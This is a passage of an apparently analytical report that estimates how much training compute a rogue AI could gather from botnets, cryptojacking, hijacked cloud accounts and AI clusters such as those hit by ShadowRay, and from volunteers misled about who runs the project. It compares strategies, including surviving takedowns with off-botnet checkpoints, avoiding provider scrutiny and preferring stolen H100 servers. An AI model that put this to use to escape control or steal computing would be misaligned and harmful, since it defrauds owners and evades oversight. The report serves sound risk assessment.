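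Counting addresses can also undercount machines, because computers behind one router usually share an address. The 330 contributor nodes in Pluralis-8B came from 208 addresses. Over months or years, though, the overcount from changing addresses matters more. US authorities linked 911 S5, a botnet that sold access to other people's home connections, to more than 19 million addresses. It had operated for about eight years, so the number of machines it could use at any one time was almost certainly far smaller.

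### Hours in the day

More than 60,000 Torpig machines were active at any given time. That is between a third and a half of the infected population, depending on whether one counts all the machines seen in the ten days or only the 133,500 estimated above, so each machine was on for an average of eight to 11 hours a day.

These machines were online, but not necessarily idle. Computers are often on because their owners are using them, so fewer hours would be available for training unless owners left them running overnight. Habits have also changed since 2009, so eight to 11 hours is only a rough starting point.

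### Turnover in Pluralis-8B

The Pluralis-8B training run survived 669 joins and 607 departures among its contributor nodes, according to Avraham and colleagues. About 61 nodes were connected at any time during the roughly 34 days that the run was open to outsiders. That makes about 2,070 node-days, which divided by 669 joins gives an average stay of about three days. Some nodes left and came back, so this average is for one continuous stay, not the total time a machine contributed.

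A three-day stay is short by datacenter standards. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated chip failures, and Pluralis's contributors left about 120 times as often as those chips failed.

The run coped partly because replacements were always waiting. Computers at 612 addresses tried to join, but only about a third of those addresses ever had one admitted. Successful applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours, usually because the run was full. A rogue AI would need a similar reserve of infected machines to fill gaps as quickly.

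Pluralis also tested sudden departures before the run, replacing the model with simplified stand-ins that produced realistic network traffic. The team disconnected up to five contributors from one stage while they were sending their weights to be averaged. More than 90 percent of the data still arrived, and later rounds were normal. Disconnecting four of the machines that did the averaging left some rounds incomplete, but the system soon recovered. These tests measured communication, not how repeated losses would affect what a model learns.

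A separate test with a real one-billion-parameter model did measure learning. The team made some workers fail during averaging, at first in one round out of five and later in every round. Learning slowed noticeably while fewer than about 85 percent of the expected workers completed each round, and sped up again once the failing workers were gone.

The 85 percent figure comes from one run of a small model, and Avraham and colleagues present it as an approximate operating limit. Most of the faulty workers stayed connected and kept failing rather than leaving. A worker that stays but misses the averaging can go on training with weights that no longer match the others', which can't happen once a worker has left. The limit may therefore be too strict for a run whose machines disappear.

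### How short could the average stay be?

Suppose that machines leave at random and independently of one another, that each departure costs the run one machine in the next averaging round, and that a fully working replacement arrives before the round after that. Suppose also that nothing else goes wrong. If T is the average stay and t is the time between rounds, then:

share of machines missing from a round = 1 − e^(−t/T)

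Pluralis-8B averaged weights every 20 steps, or about every 19 minutes at the run's overall pace. The share of machines missing from each round of averaging reaches 15 percent when the average stay falls to about two hours. With three-day stays it is only 0.4 percent, so the run had a wide margin on this measure.

However, the assumption about replacements is much too generous. A contributor joining Pluralis-8B started with an out-of-date saved copy of its stage. For the next 400 steps, a full cycle of averaging, it received averaged weights but did no training. For another 100 steps, it processed text to bring its optimizer up to date, but this work did not count towards the stage's progress. The two phases took about eight hours in total.

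If departures are random, the share of newcomers that stay long enough to finish catching up is e^(−8/T), with T in hours. In a steady population, this is also the share of connected machines that are fully taking part.

| Average stay | Machines missing from a round | Newcomers that finish catching up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.4% | 89% |
| 1 day | 1.3% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 3.9% | 37% |
| 2 hours | 15% | 2% |

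If machines stayed for only two hours, almost all of those connected would still be catching up, and the run would be nearly useless long before averaging became the problem. Even with eight-hour stays, nearly two-thirds of the machines would be contributing nothing. The practical minimum stay for a system like Pluralis's is therefore closer to a day than to two hours.

Home computers might do worse than the table implies, because the table assumes random departures, which include some very long stays. If every computer were instead on for exactly eight hours a day, each would finish catching up just as its owner switched it off, and none would contribute anything.

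A machine that finishes catching up also loses some of its work when it leaves. On average, it loses about three hours of work, or half an averaging cycle, because those changes never reach the other machines. That is a small part of a three-day stay, but in a 12-hour stay it is a large part of the time left after catching up.

### Bringing newcomers up to date

Catching up doesn't always take eight hours. Pluralis's own machines could usually skip catching up because they copied the current state directly from one another over fast connections. The system let a new machine start work immediately if its copy was no more than three steps old.

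A home computer's connection would probably be too slow to meet that condition. The full-precision weights and optimizer data for one middle stage come to about 11 gigabytes. Three steps took just under three minutes, so downloading the data in that time would require about 500 megabits per second. At the worldwide median of 100 megabits per second, the download would take almost 15 minutes, and the copy would arrive about 15 steps old.

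Perhaps 15 steps would do little harm. Pluralis chose the three-step limit and did not report testing looser ones. Averaging more of the weights in each round would also shorten the wait but increase traffic. A better design could therefore make shorter stays useful, but the published run does not show how short.

Sending the model to every newcomer also takes bandwidth. If 10,000 machines each downloaded 11 gigabytes once a day, the total would be 110 terabytes, or about 10 gigabits per second around the clock, which is as much as 180 average American home connections can upload. That would be manageable if the uploading were spread across all the machines. Pluralis instead sent the model to its contributors from commercial cloud storage, which a rogue AI would have to replace or pay for.

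A returning computer might avoid most of the download by keeping its old copy of the model on disk, since the 400 steps of averaging replace every weight and would gradually bring that copy up to date. But the computer would still spend most of every working day catching up.

### Nights and mornings

The calculations so far assume that machines leave independently, but home computers in the same region tend to go offline at around the same time. Half of Torpig's machines were in six countries that share a time zone: Italy, Germany, Poland, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands. A botnet like that could lose a large part of its computing power within a few hours every evening.

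A training run can survive losing many workers at once. In a test with unequal workers, Avraham and colleagues cut each of the two middle stages from 16 workers to eight, and the model kept learning at about the same rate per step. However, a home botnet would have no steady core like the eight workers that remained in each stage unless the rogue AI also controlled some servers.

The Pluralis-8B run lost many contributors at once near step 40,000, possibly because a hosting company had an outage. This disturbed the training loss, which took a few thousand steps to recover. At the run's average pace of about 16 hours per 1,000 steps, that was more than a day. If a botnet lost machines on a similar scale every evening, it would not have time to recover before the next evening.

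Training would also slow down, because when one stage loses most of its machines, the machines in the other stages have to wait. If a stage lost all its machines, training would stop until other machines had loaded that stage's weights. The rogue AI could reduce this risk by spreading each stage's machines across several time zones, but the longer network delays would slow training further.

In the morning, the machines would all rejoin at the same time. Pluralis limited how many could join at once because each new machine changed the shared directory that machines used to find one another. With only about 60 contributors, directory lookups took nine or ten times as long once outsiders joined, although the delays later settled. Nobody has tried readmitting thousands of home computers every morning.

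### Replacing cleaned machines

A botnet also has to replace machines permanently as owners clean, upgrade or discard them. The number of new infections needed each day is:

machines needed at once ÷ (share available at any time × average infection in days)

Suppose a rogue AI wants 10,000 machines training at any moment. With graphics cards like those of Pluralis's contributors, they would have a combined rated speed of about 3,000 H100s. If a third of the infected machines are available at a time, as the lower estimate for Torpig suggests, the AI needs 30,000 infected machines. To replace those it loses, it must add about 1,100 a day if infections last four weeks, but only about 40 if they last as long as Conficker's. Torpig added 4,900 a day, so both rates look achievable.

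But this assumes that every infected machine can train. The previous section estimated that only one in a thousand gaming PCs meets Pluralis's hardware requirements. If the same share of infected machines does, the rogue AI must infect 1.1 million machines a day in the first case and 39,000 in the second, about 225 and eight times Torpig's rate. If better software made two-thirds of the machines usable, the numbers would fall to about 1,700 and 60 a day, though weaker cards would supply less computing power.

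How long infections last therefore matters less than how many of the infected machines are usable. The two estimates of infection length differ by a factor of about 29, while the two estimates of suitability differ by a factor of more than 600. The example also leaves out the time machines spend catching up and the machines that others cannot reach. Pluralis required all of its workers to be reachable from the public internet, but only a fifth of Torpig's machines were.

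### A takedown

Some botnets have lasted much longer than the three months that Covenant-72B needed. 911 S5 operated from 2014 to 2022, and Qakbot, which criminals used to break into company networks, lasted from 2008 to 2023. But Conficker's operators lost control of their botnet within about a year of the worm's appearance, and Torpig's lost control to the researchers for ten days before taking it back. These famous botnets are a biased sample, because one that defenders stop in its first month rarely becomes famous.

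A takedown affects all of a botnet's machines at once. In August 2023, an FBI-led operation took control of the Qakbot botnet and removed its software from infected machines. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 of them. Spreading a training run over several botnets might not be enough protection. In May 2024, police in several countries disrupted a number of botnets within a few days in Operation Endgame.

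A takedown can end a training run without cleaning any machines if it cuts off the operator's control of them. Conficker's operators lost the use of a million machines that were still infected. Replacements for a training run usually come from the same botnet, so a rogue AI that lost control of its botnet would also lose the machines it held in reserve. Pluralis, by contrast, could still admit new contributors after the mass departure near step 40,000.

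Saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, would limit how much training is lost when machines go offline. Pluralis saved one every 500 steps, so losing every machine would have erased at most about eight hours of training. A checkpoint of the entire model with its optimizer data would be roughly 100 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary disk. As long as one copy survived outside the botnet, the rogue AI could resume from it when it had enough machines again.

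Finding replacement machines could take far longer than redoing the lost training. At Torpig's rate of infection, a rogue AI could replace the example's 30,000 machines in about six days if every newly infected machine were suitable. If only one in a thousand were suitable, it would take almost 17 years.

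## How much computing power do cryptojackers steal?

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines or cloud accounts without permission. It provides the best available measure of stolen computing power because the thieves want the computing itself and the mining leaves a record of payments. The botnets in the previous section mostly stole data or sold access to other people's machines, so their size shows how many machines criminals can control, but not how much computing they can get out of them.

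A mining computer makes repeated guesses, called hashes, at a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves the puzzle first earns new coins. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and divides the coins in proportion to each miner's work. A pool's payments can therefore be used to measure how much computing a miner did. But mining machines guess independently and exchange almost no data with one another, so a botnet that mines well might still be useless for training a model.

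### Following the coins

The most thorough estimate of the total is now old. For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which about a million were miners. They examined and ran the samples to find the account, or wallet, that each one earned coins for. Then they asked the largest mining pools how much each wallet had received, and grouped samples that shared wallets or servers into campaigns.

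Most of the campaigns that earned substantial amounts mined Monero, a cryptocurrency whose transactions are hard to trace. The researchers found 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had earned at least 741,000 coins in about four and a half years. That was 4.4 percent of the Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million at the exchange rates they used. Ten campaigns earned 60 percent of the coins, and the largest alone earned 22 percent.

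These totals are probably too low. Nearly 5,000 of the accounts in the malware belonged to a pool that publishes no payments, about twice the number of wallets the researchers could measure. The researchers also left out most samples that fewer than ten antivirus products recognized. Monero changed its mining puzzle three times during the study, and each time between 72 and 96 percent of the campaigns stopped earning. Their outdated miners could still have been running on infected machines, but the pools no longer paid for the work. The totals could also include some computing that wasn't stolen, because the researchers counted every payment to a criminal's wallet, even if some of it came from the criminal's own computer. They thought this was unlikely to matter much.

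The figures do not apply to the present. The campaigns earned an average of 13,700 coins a month, but Monero now issues only about 13,000 a month to all miners combined. A thief's share of new coins is a better measure because it roughly equals the thief's share of all mining, but the 4.4 percent is an average over years in which early coins took far less computation to mine than later ones. Dollar values are an even worse measure of computing power. One campaign mined 42,000 coins worth $323,000, while another mined about half as many and made $5 million because it was paid when the price was high.

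Repeating the study with current data would be difficult, since even an openly run pool is hard to measure. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) examines Qubic, a pool that claimed a majority of Monero's mining power. Qubic's hash rate (hashes per second) was hard to measure directly, so the paper estimates it from the pool's share of blocks (batches of transactions). That share averaged 23 percent and came close to half only for short periods. Stolen mining is harder to distinguish from the rest, because a block from an infected machine looks the same as any other.

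### Counting the machines

Payments show how much work a campaign did, but not how many machines did it. For some wallets, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil obtained the number of internet addresses that had connected to a pool. Two wallets from the largest campaign had 5,352 and 8,099 addresses. A wallet from a smaller campaign they named USA-138 had more than 13,000, and they called this a medium-sized botnet.

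Addresses are an unreliable count of machines, as Torpig showed, and the number of coins earned is not a reliable measure of either. The same operator ran both of those wallets, but the first earned 0.07 coins per address and the second 0.16. The difference could come from faster machines, longer infections or more machines behind each address.

The best recent case is PoeLLM, a server botnet that network operator Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, has tracked since April 2026. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* reports that most of the victims were in the United States and Western Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, the main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service. The campaign was still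 infecting new servers when Lumen published its findings.

The figure of 3,400 counts every server infected since the campaign began. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, puts the number active on the busiest days at about 800, and Clubic's *Pour piloter son malware, ce pirate a caché les adresses* gives a peak of just over 800. Both take the number from Lumen, so they do not confirm each other. The peak is the right figure to use for computing power, and even then less than a quarter of PoeLLM's victims were working at once. Servers normally run all day, so the gap is probably due more to infections ending than to machines being off.

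Some cryptojackers skip infection and run their miners inside web pages, using visitors' computers for as long as the page stays open. Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* reports that a security firm found more than 3,500 websites with such a script. This method seems to earn little. In a 2018 study that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite, 1,735 websites earned an estimated 747 coins a month, about a twentieth of what the malware campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's own study averaged. Visitors who leave after a few minutes would be even less useful for training, because bringing a new machine up to date takes hours.

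### Counting attacks

Most recent figures come from security companies, which count what their products and sensors detect and sell protection against the same attacks. Lumen and Microsoft also sell security services, and Microsoft is the source of the best evidence on graphics cards below. Selling security gives all these companies a reason to publish alarming figures, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. They also rarely explain their methods as fully as an academic paper would.

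The most quoted recent figure comes from the American firm GreyNoise, which wrote that cloud cryptojacking had risen roughly 20 percent in 2025. Hindustan Times repeated the number for cryptojacking in general. GreyNoise published the figure in early November, before the year was over, and its summary gave no source and didn't define "activity". The measurements it did describe were of attempts to break into web servers. The figure may well be right for the cloud, but it can't be used to update the 2019 total.

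Attack counts can also change sharply. ITPro's *Cryptojacking attacks surge 399% globally as threat actors diversify tactics* covers an earlier count by SonicWall, a firewall maker. A fivefold rise in attacks does not mean that thieves had five times as much computing power, because an attack that a firewall blocks gives them none, and one that succeeds might give them an old laptop or a large server.

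Detecting the mining itself would be more informative, but it is error-prone. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoCatch*, put the industry's average false-positive rate at around 30 percent and say their own method brings it below 5 percent. However, they tested it on roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic. Mining is a tiny part of the traffic on a real network, so false alarms could still outnumber real cases there. Mining traffic also does not show whether anyone stole the computing power, because an employee mining on an office computer may produce much the same traffic as a thief who has infected it.

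Counts of mining will also miss other uses of stolen machines. Darktrace, another security company, describes attackers switching to other ways of earning cryptocurrency because defenders have become good at spotting the usual mining program. One scheme paid for keeping a connection open, which took almost no computing. Another paid for work on a distributed computing project, which is closer to what a rogue AI would want.

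The companies also disagree about which machines thieves prefer. GreyNoise says thieves prefer servers because they are more powerful and run continuously. But Alex Delamotte of the security firm SentinelOne told Hindustan Times that personal laptops and phones have replaced corporate servers as the main targets, which she attributes to Monero's rising value. Each company may be describing only the attacks that its own customers and sensors encounter.

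### Processors and graphics cards

Most cryptojacking runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), so multiplying the number of mining machines by the speed of a graphics card would greatly overestimate the stolen training compute.

The reason is Monero's mining puzzle, which its developers chose because specialized chips handle it poorly. Such chips had made Bitcoin mining pointless on ordinary computers years ago, and Monero's developers wanted people to be able to mine at home. The current puzzle, RandomX, in use since 2019, makes a computer run short random programs that constantly read from a large block of memory. This suits an ordinary processor but wastes most of a graphics card. Training a model, by contrast, consists mainly of huge numbers of identical multiplications, which a graphics card can do at the same time.

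A hash rate therefore has no fixed equivalent in FLOP/s. Adding a powerful graphics card to a computer would not make it mine Monero faster, but could let it train a model perhaps a hundred times faster. Miners also do not always use the whole processor. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes one that limited itself to half of the processor's capacity on a decoy server that appeared to be running an AI model.

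PoeLLM may not be an exception, even though it mainly infected servers running AI software. Tom's Hardware cites Lumen's view that such servers attract attackers partly for their graphics chips, but much of this software does not need them. LiteLLM passes requests to models that usually run elsewhere, Gotenberg converts documents to PDF, and Gitea stores program code. Only Ollama, which runs open-weight models on the owner's hardware, gives much reason to expect a graphics chip, and it can run small models without one.

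The clearest evidence that cryptojackers target graphics cards comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported a campaign in May 2026 aimed at PC enthusiasts, who are likely to own powerful cards. The campaign used three mining programs, all focused on graphics cards, and Microsoft had linked it to more than 150 malicious domains since March. Microsoft contrasts it with most earlier campaigns, which infected as many machines as possible and earned a little from each.

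In some ways this campaign already resembles what a rogue AI would need. The malware reported each machine's processor, graphics card, memory and idle time to its operators, which is much the same information a training run uses to assign work. It also stopped mining when the owner was using the computer or the card was busy with something else, as a training program would probably have to. Microsoft's report shows that criminals can select for good cards, but not how many they have, because it lists domains rather than victims.

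### From mining to training

PoeLLM is the best case to convert into FLOP/s because it is recent and has a figure for machines active at the same time. The main unknown is the hardware. An ordinary processor core can perform about 80 billion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. If the servers had between four and 64 cores each, they were rated at between 0.3 and 5 trillion FLOP/s each. Together, the 800 servers would have had the rated speed of 0.25 to 4 H100s.

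The chips that trained Pluralis-8B delivered about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only 22 percent of their combined peak. The table uses the same percentage for PoeLLM and three comparison cases.

| Machines running at once | Rated speed of each, in trillion FLOP/s | Delivered FLOP/s | Compared with Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 server processors (PoeLLM at its peak) | 0.3–5 | 5 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6–10% |
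| 13,000 home processors (one per USA-138 address) | 0.2–1 | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 6–32% |
| 233,000 home processors (a third of Qakbot's machines) | 0.2–1 | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1–5.7 times |
| 800 mid-range gaming cards (hypothetical) | 25–100 | 4 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.5–2 times |

The second row is a generous estimate because it assumes that every address was a separate computer and that all of them were on at once. The third row is for a hypothetical botnet the size of Qakbot, which was not mainly a mining operation, with a third of its machines available at a time. Even that botnet would provide only about as much computing power as 25 to 130 H100s in a datacenter. If PoeLLM had the same number of mid-range gaming cards instead of its processors, its computing power would be close to Pluralis-8B's.

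The estimate in the first row could be too low. Some recent server processors have special circuits for AI arithmetic and would exceed the range. Graphics cards would matter more. If 40 of the 800 servers each had one as fast as the average contributor's card in Pluralis-8B, those cards would provide about three times as much computing power as the upper estimate for all 800 processors. The botnet's computing power therefore depends less on its size than on how many of its victims ran models on their own hardware.

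For the home processors, 22 percent is almost certainly too optimistic. Even at 22 percent, a processor rated at half a trillion FLOP/s would need more than three minutes to process one 4,096-token sequence in one of Pluralis's middle stages. Pluralis-8B handled about 41 sequences per second, so keeping up would take more than 8,000 processors in each stage, far more than could usefully share one. Pluralis had about 16 machines per stage. Processors can use the computer's main memory, which is usually larger than a graphics card's, but the extra memory helps little when the work is this slow.

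Gaming cards look much better on speed alone. Between 400 and 1,600 mid-range cards running at once could match Pluralis-8B's delivered rate. If a third of infected PCs were available at any given time, a thief would need about 1,200 to 4,900 of them, well within the size of known mining botnets. A campaign like the one Microsoft found could plausibly collect enough speed for a run of that size, but most of its cards would probably have less memory than Pluralis required.

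### Spending the coins

A rogue AI could get more training compute from stolen processors by mining cryptocurrency on them and using the proceeds to rent better chips. The largest campaign that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found made about $20 million in just under three years, or nearly $600,000 a month. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that would pay for about 400 of them running continuously. In 90 days, at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The rented chips could also be in one datacenter, so the rogue AI would not need decentralized training.

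However, that campaign benefited from the cryptocurrency boom of 2017 and 2018, and the researchers did not know when or whether its operators sold their coins. Cryptojacking now looks less lucrative. If cryptojackers still did 4.4 percent of Monero mining, they would together earn about 570 coins a month. At $300 a coin, that would rent fewer than 120 H100s, and a rogue AI would get only a share of the coins. It would also have to find someone willing to rent it the chips.

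Mining is a wasteful way to use stolen hardware, too. Hindustan Times quotes a 2022 estimate from Sysdig, which sells cloud security, that victims pay an average of $53 for computing for every dollar a thief mines. At that rate, a thief who spent the coins on rented computing would get about 2 percent of what the victims paid for. The share varies widely, and was closer to 28 percent in an American case that ended in a prison sentence in 2025, in which a man mined nearly $1 million in coins and left cloud providers with more than $3.5 million in unpaid fees. At either rate, a thief with access to datacenter chips would get far more training done by using them directly than by mining coins to rent others.

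## What could hijacked cloud accounts and servers supply?

A thief who takes over a cloud account can rent machines in its owner's name, including ones with datacenter chips. A server with eight H100s has enough graphics memory to train a model with up to 40 billion parameters, before counting activations. Matching that memory would take 80 gaming cards with 8 gigabytes each. The server also runs day and night. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed between cloud servers, it can upload a 140-gigabyte update in less than two minutes, compared with about three hours over a home connection.

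The owner of a hijacked cloud account gets billed for the computing it uses. Providers also cap how many machines of each kind an account can run, and new accounts usually can't run the best chips until the provider approves a request. The provider can also switch off every machine in the account at once, whereas doing that to a thousand infected home computers would require taking over the botnet first.

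### What thieves have charged to other people

The best-documented case is the American one mentioned in the previous section, though it was a fraud, not a hijacking. Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks of Nebraska obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He opened the accounts himself and never paid. He deceived the providers into approving higher levels of service, so their limits at most delayed him. The office's earlier release, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), adds that the providers let him defer payment. They asked about his usage and unpaid balances, but the fraud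 still lasted about eight months.

FedScoop reported that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) learned from Microsoft in the autumn of 2024 that someone was mining cryptocurrency through its account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The hijacking left the agency with about half a million dollars in charges.

The third case lasted longer. Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on 9 January 2024 (Paganini, 2024, *Mastermind behind 1.8 million cryptojacking scheme arrested in Ukraine*). Police believe he mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency on an American cloud company's servers, starting in 2021. The company reported the mining to Europol, the EU's police agency, in January 2023, according to The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*. That was at least a year after the first infections and a year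 before the arrest.

Police also said the man used more than a million virtual computers (shares of a server that each behave like a separate machine). That works out to about $2 in coins per virtual computer over two years, so most of them must have been too small or too short-lived to be much use for training.

The size of the bill in that case is unknown and hard to estimate from the value of the coins. Parks's victims lost about $3.50 for every dollar he mined, which would put the Mykolaiv bill at around $7 million. The often-quoted ratio of $53 to one would put it above $100 million. That ratio comes from Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report*, which attributed $8,100 in coins to a single criminal group, TeamTNT, and put the cost to its victims at $430,000. Sysdig, a security vendor, calculated the $430,000 by comparing the cost of mining a coin on a rented Amazon machine with the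 coin's value, not by adding up actual bills.

Both ratios depend on the price of the coins and on how well the machines mine, neither of which matters for training. The bill is the right figure to convert, because a rogue AI that trained on stolen machines would get whatever computing the bill covered.

### From dollars to FLOP

In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82, close to the lower figure. Parks's $3.5 million would rent about 1.28 million H100-hours at $2.74, or 990,000 at $3.53. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so by our arithmetic the total would be between 1.4 and 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,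 or three to four times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

The transaction index covers companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and the best-known cloud providers charge more. Amazon lists an H100 at $5.97 an hour when customers reserve and pay in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). At that price, $3.5 million buys about 590,000 hours and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) reports a range of $2.20 to $12.29 an hour in July, so the same budget would buy 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the lowest price and 4 × 10²³ at the highest. These prices support only a rough estimate of about 10²⁴ FLOP.

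The conversion is also an upper bound, because it assumes that a thief today could spend the full value of the theft on the right chips. Nvidia did not announce the H100 until 2022, so Parks cannot have used any, and at least some of his machines mined Monero, which runs best on ordinary processors.

### Quotas, shortages and time

Spending $3.5 million at Amazon's price over eight months would mean running about 100 H100s around the clock. Amazon rents them in servers of eight, so the account would need a quota of 12 or 13 servers. A company that trains its own models might have that quota, but an account that hosts a website would have no reason to. If the rogue AI suddenly requested a dozen H100 servers through such an account, it would draw the attention of the provider's staff.

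Even an account with a generous quota can rent only what is available. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described on-demand chips of every type as sold out. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Amazon's requirement to pay in advance would also hinder a fraud like Parks's, which depended on letting unpaid bills accumulate.

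The table shows how quickly the total falls with fewer chips and less time. The combinations are illustrative, but the last row matches the value and duration of Parks's fraud.

| H100s | Time before someone stops the run | Bill at $5.97 an hour | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 day | $1,100 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.06% |
| 8 | 30 days | $34,000 | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7% |
| 64 | 7 days | $64,000 | 1.5 × 10²² | 3.2% |
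| 64 | 90 days | $825,000 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 41% |
| 100 | 8 months | $3.5 million | 8.4 × 10²³ | 175% |

One server running for a month would supply about a hundredth of the computation in the last row, and about a quarter of what Pluralis-8B took. The USAID bill of half a million dollars falls between the extremes. IntuitionLabs gives Azure's price as $6.98 per H100-hour, so that money would buy about 72,000 hours, or 10²³ FLOP, roughly three times Pluralis-8B's total. This is also an upper bound, because nothing suggests that the account could have rented that many H100s.

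It is hard to say which row is most realistic. Parks lasted eight months, and the Mykolaiv scheme ran for at least a year before the provider went to Europol, so a theft can last a long time. But as with famous botnets, the public cases probably make cloud theft look more durable than it usually is. Both schemes also began in 2021, when an H100's worth of computing was much less scarce. A provider with a waiting list for its chips has more reason to check who is using them.

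### Clusters that already run AI

A thief could avoid the quota by taking over machines that are already running. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign of the same name in which criminals took over clusters on several continents to mine cryptocurrency. The clusters used Ray, an open-source program for dividing AI work among many machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz work at Oligo Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack. They found the campaign in early November 2025 and think it may have been active since September 2024.

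The most widely repeated figure was 230,500, the number of publicly accessible Ray servers reported by The Hacker News (2025). It counts servers that anyone on the internet can reach, whether or not criminals control them. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, and they give no total for infected servers. Some of the rest were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Only a few thousand servers were exposed at the time of the pair's first investigation, published in March 2024, and honeypots may explain part of the increase. The count also doesn't show how many of the servers have graphics chips.

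One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand active nodes, and Lumelsky and Elbaz estimated that renting it would cost over $3 million a year. That is about 34 cents per node per hour. They estimated that a single A100, the datacenter chip that came before the H100, costs $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the nodes cannot have had one. Even if A100s accounted for the whole $3 million, the cluster would have had only about 100 of them, with the combined rated speed of about 30 H100s. In 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could have performed about 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of Covenant-72B's total.

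The attackers specifically looked for A100s and took over some clusters that had them. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how many of these chips the campaign held, so it is impossible to tell whether they could have trained a large model. Some of the clusters also contained source code, datasets and trained models. These would save a rogue AI some work, although it could download most of what it needed.

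The campaign continued after code-hosting sites removed the attackers' accounts twice in November 2025. The attackers were back within five days the first time and two hours the second. But a campaign can last for more than a year while the attackers gain and lose individual clusters. A training run depends on how long they keep each cluster, and there is little evidence about that. In one cluster, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw an intruder's connection that had been open for 22 hours, which is a short time for pretraining.

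Rival criminals were another hazard. Several groups competed for the same clusters and shut down one another's miners, and sometimes the owner's work too. A miner loses almost nothing when it is shut down, but a training run loses all progress since its last checkpoint, and it may lose the checkpoints too if they are stored on the same machines.

### Servers or home computers?

A few stolen clusters would contribute much more to a training run than many home machines. One server with eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak delivers as much computing as 150 to 580 mid-range gaming cards running at 22 percent, the rate Pluralis-8B achieved. If a third of infected PCs are available at any time, matching one server would take about 440 to 1,750 gaming PCs. Even this overstates what the PCs could contribute, because it ignores the time they would spend catching up after each absence and assumes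 that their cards have enough memory to take part.

The advantage grows when the rogue AI combines several sites. Suppose it held seven clusters of 16 H100s. Each cluster could hold a full replica of a fairly large model, so the model would not have to be split across the internet. In Rahman's simulator, seven replicas of 16 chips each had an efficiency of about 0.60. At that rate, 90 days of training would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training in one place. Matching the raw speed of those 112 chips would take thousands of gaming PCs, which would lose far more of that speed to pipelines, churn and the replica penalty.

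This arrangement also needs no new engineering, because Covenant-72B already trained across sites like these while peers came and went. A run that can replace peers this way could survive losing a cluster every few days if the rogue AI kept finding new ones, which is the difficult part. A single alert administrator could remove a seventh of the computing power, whereas a botnet of home computers can lose a hundred machines without much effect.

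Hijacked servers would be most useful for work that finishes quickly. The 18 hours of training in Pluralis's Mac run would cost $66 at $3.68 an hour, SemiAnalysis's April 2026 price for a B200. A rogue AI could use home computers for the practice attempts and a stolen server for the training, so that each kind of machine does the work it is best suited to. However, the gains might be small, as they were for INTELLECT-2.

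## Could a rogue AI recruit volunteers instead?

The owners of infected computers and hijacked accounts will take them back once they notice the intrusion. A rogue AI could avoid this problem by asking people to contribute computing power. It might set up what looks like an ordinary research project or startup, publish a program and invite people to run it as volunteers or for pay. The contributors would know that their machines were training a model, but not that an AI directed the project.

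Volunteers can remove several obstacles to using home computers by changing the router setting that blocks incoming connections, leaving the machine on overnight and restarting the program when it crashes. But the project would have to operate in public, and people would need a reason to join it.

### Folding@home

Folding@home, the protein-simulation network, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, it started simulating proteins from the virus, and volunteers rushed to join. On 12 April 2020, the network reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days is based on that speed. About 6,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would match it, so even this record falls short of the 10,000 H100s that METR's researchers disagreed about.

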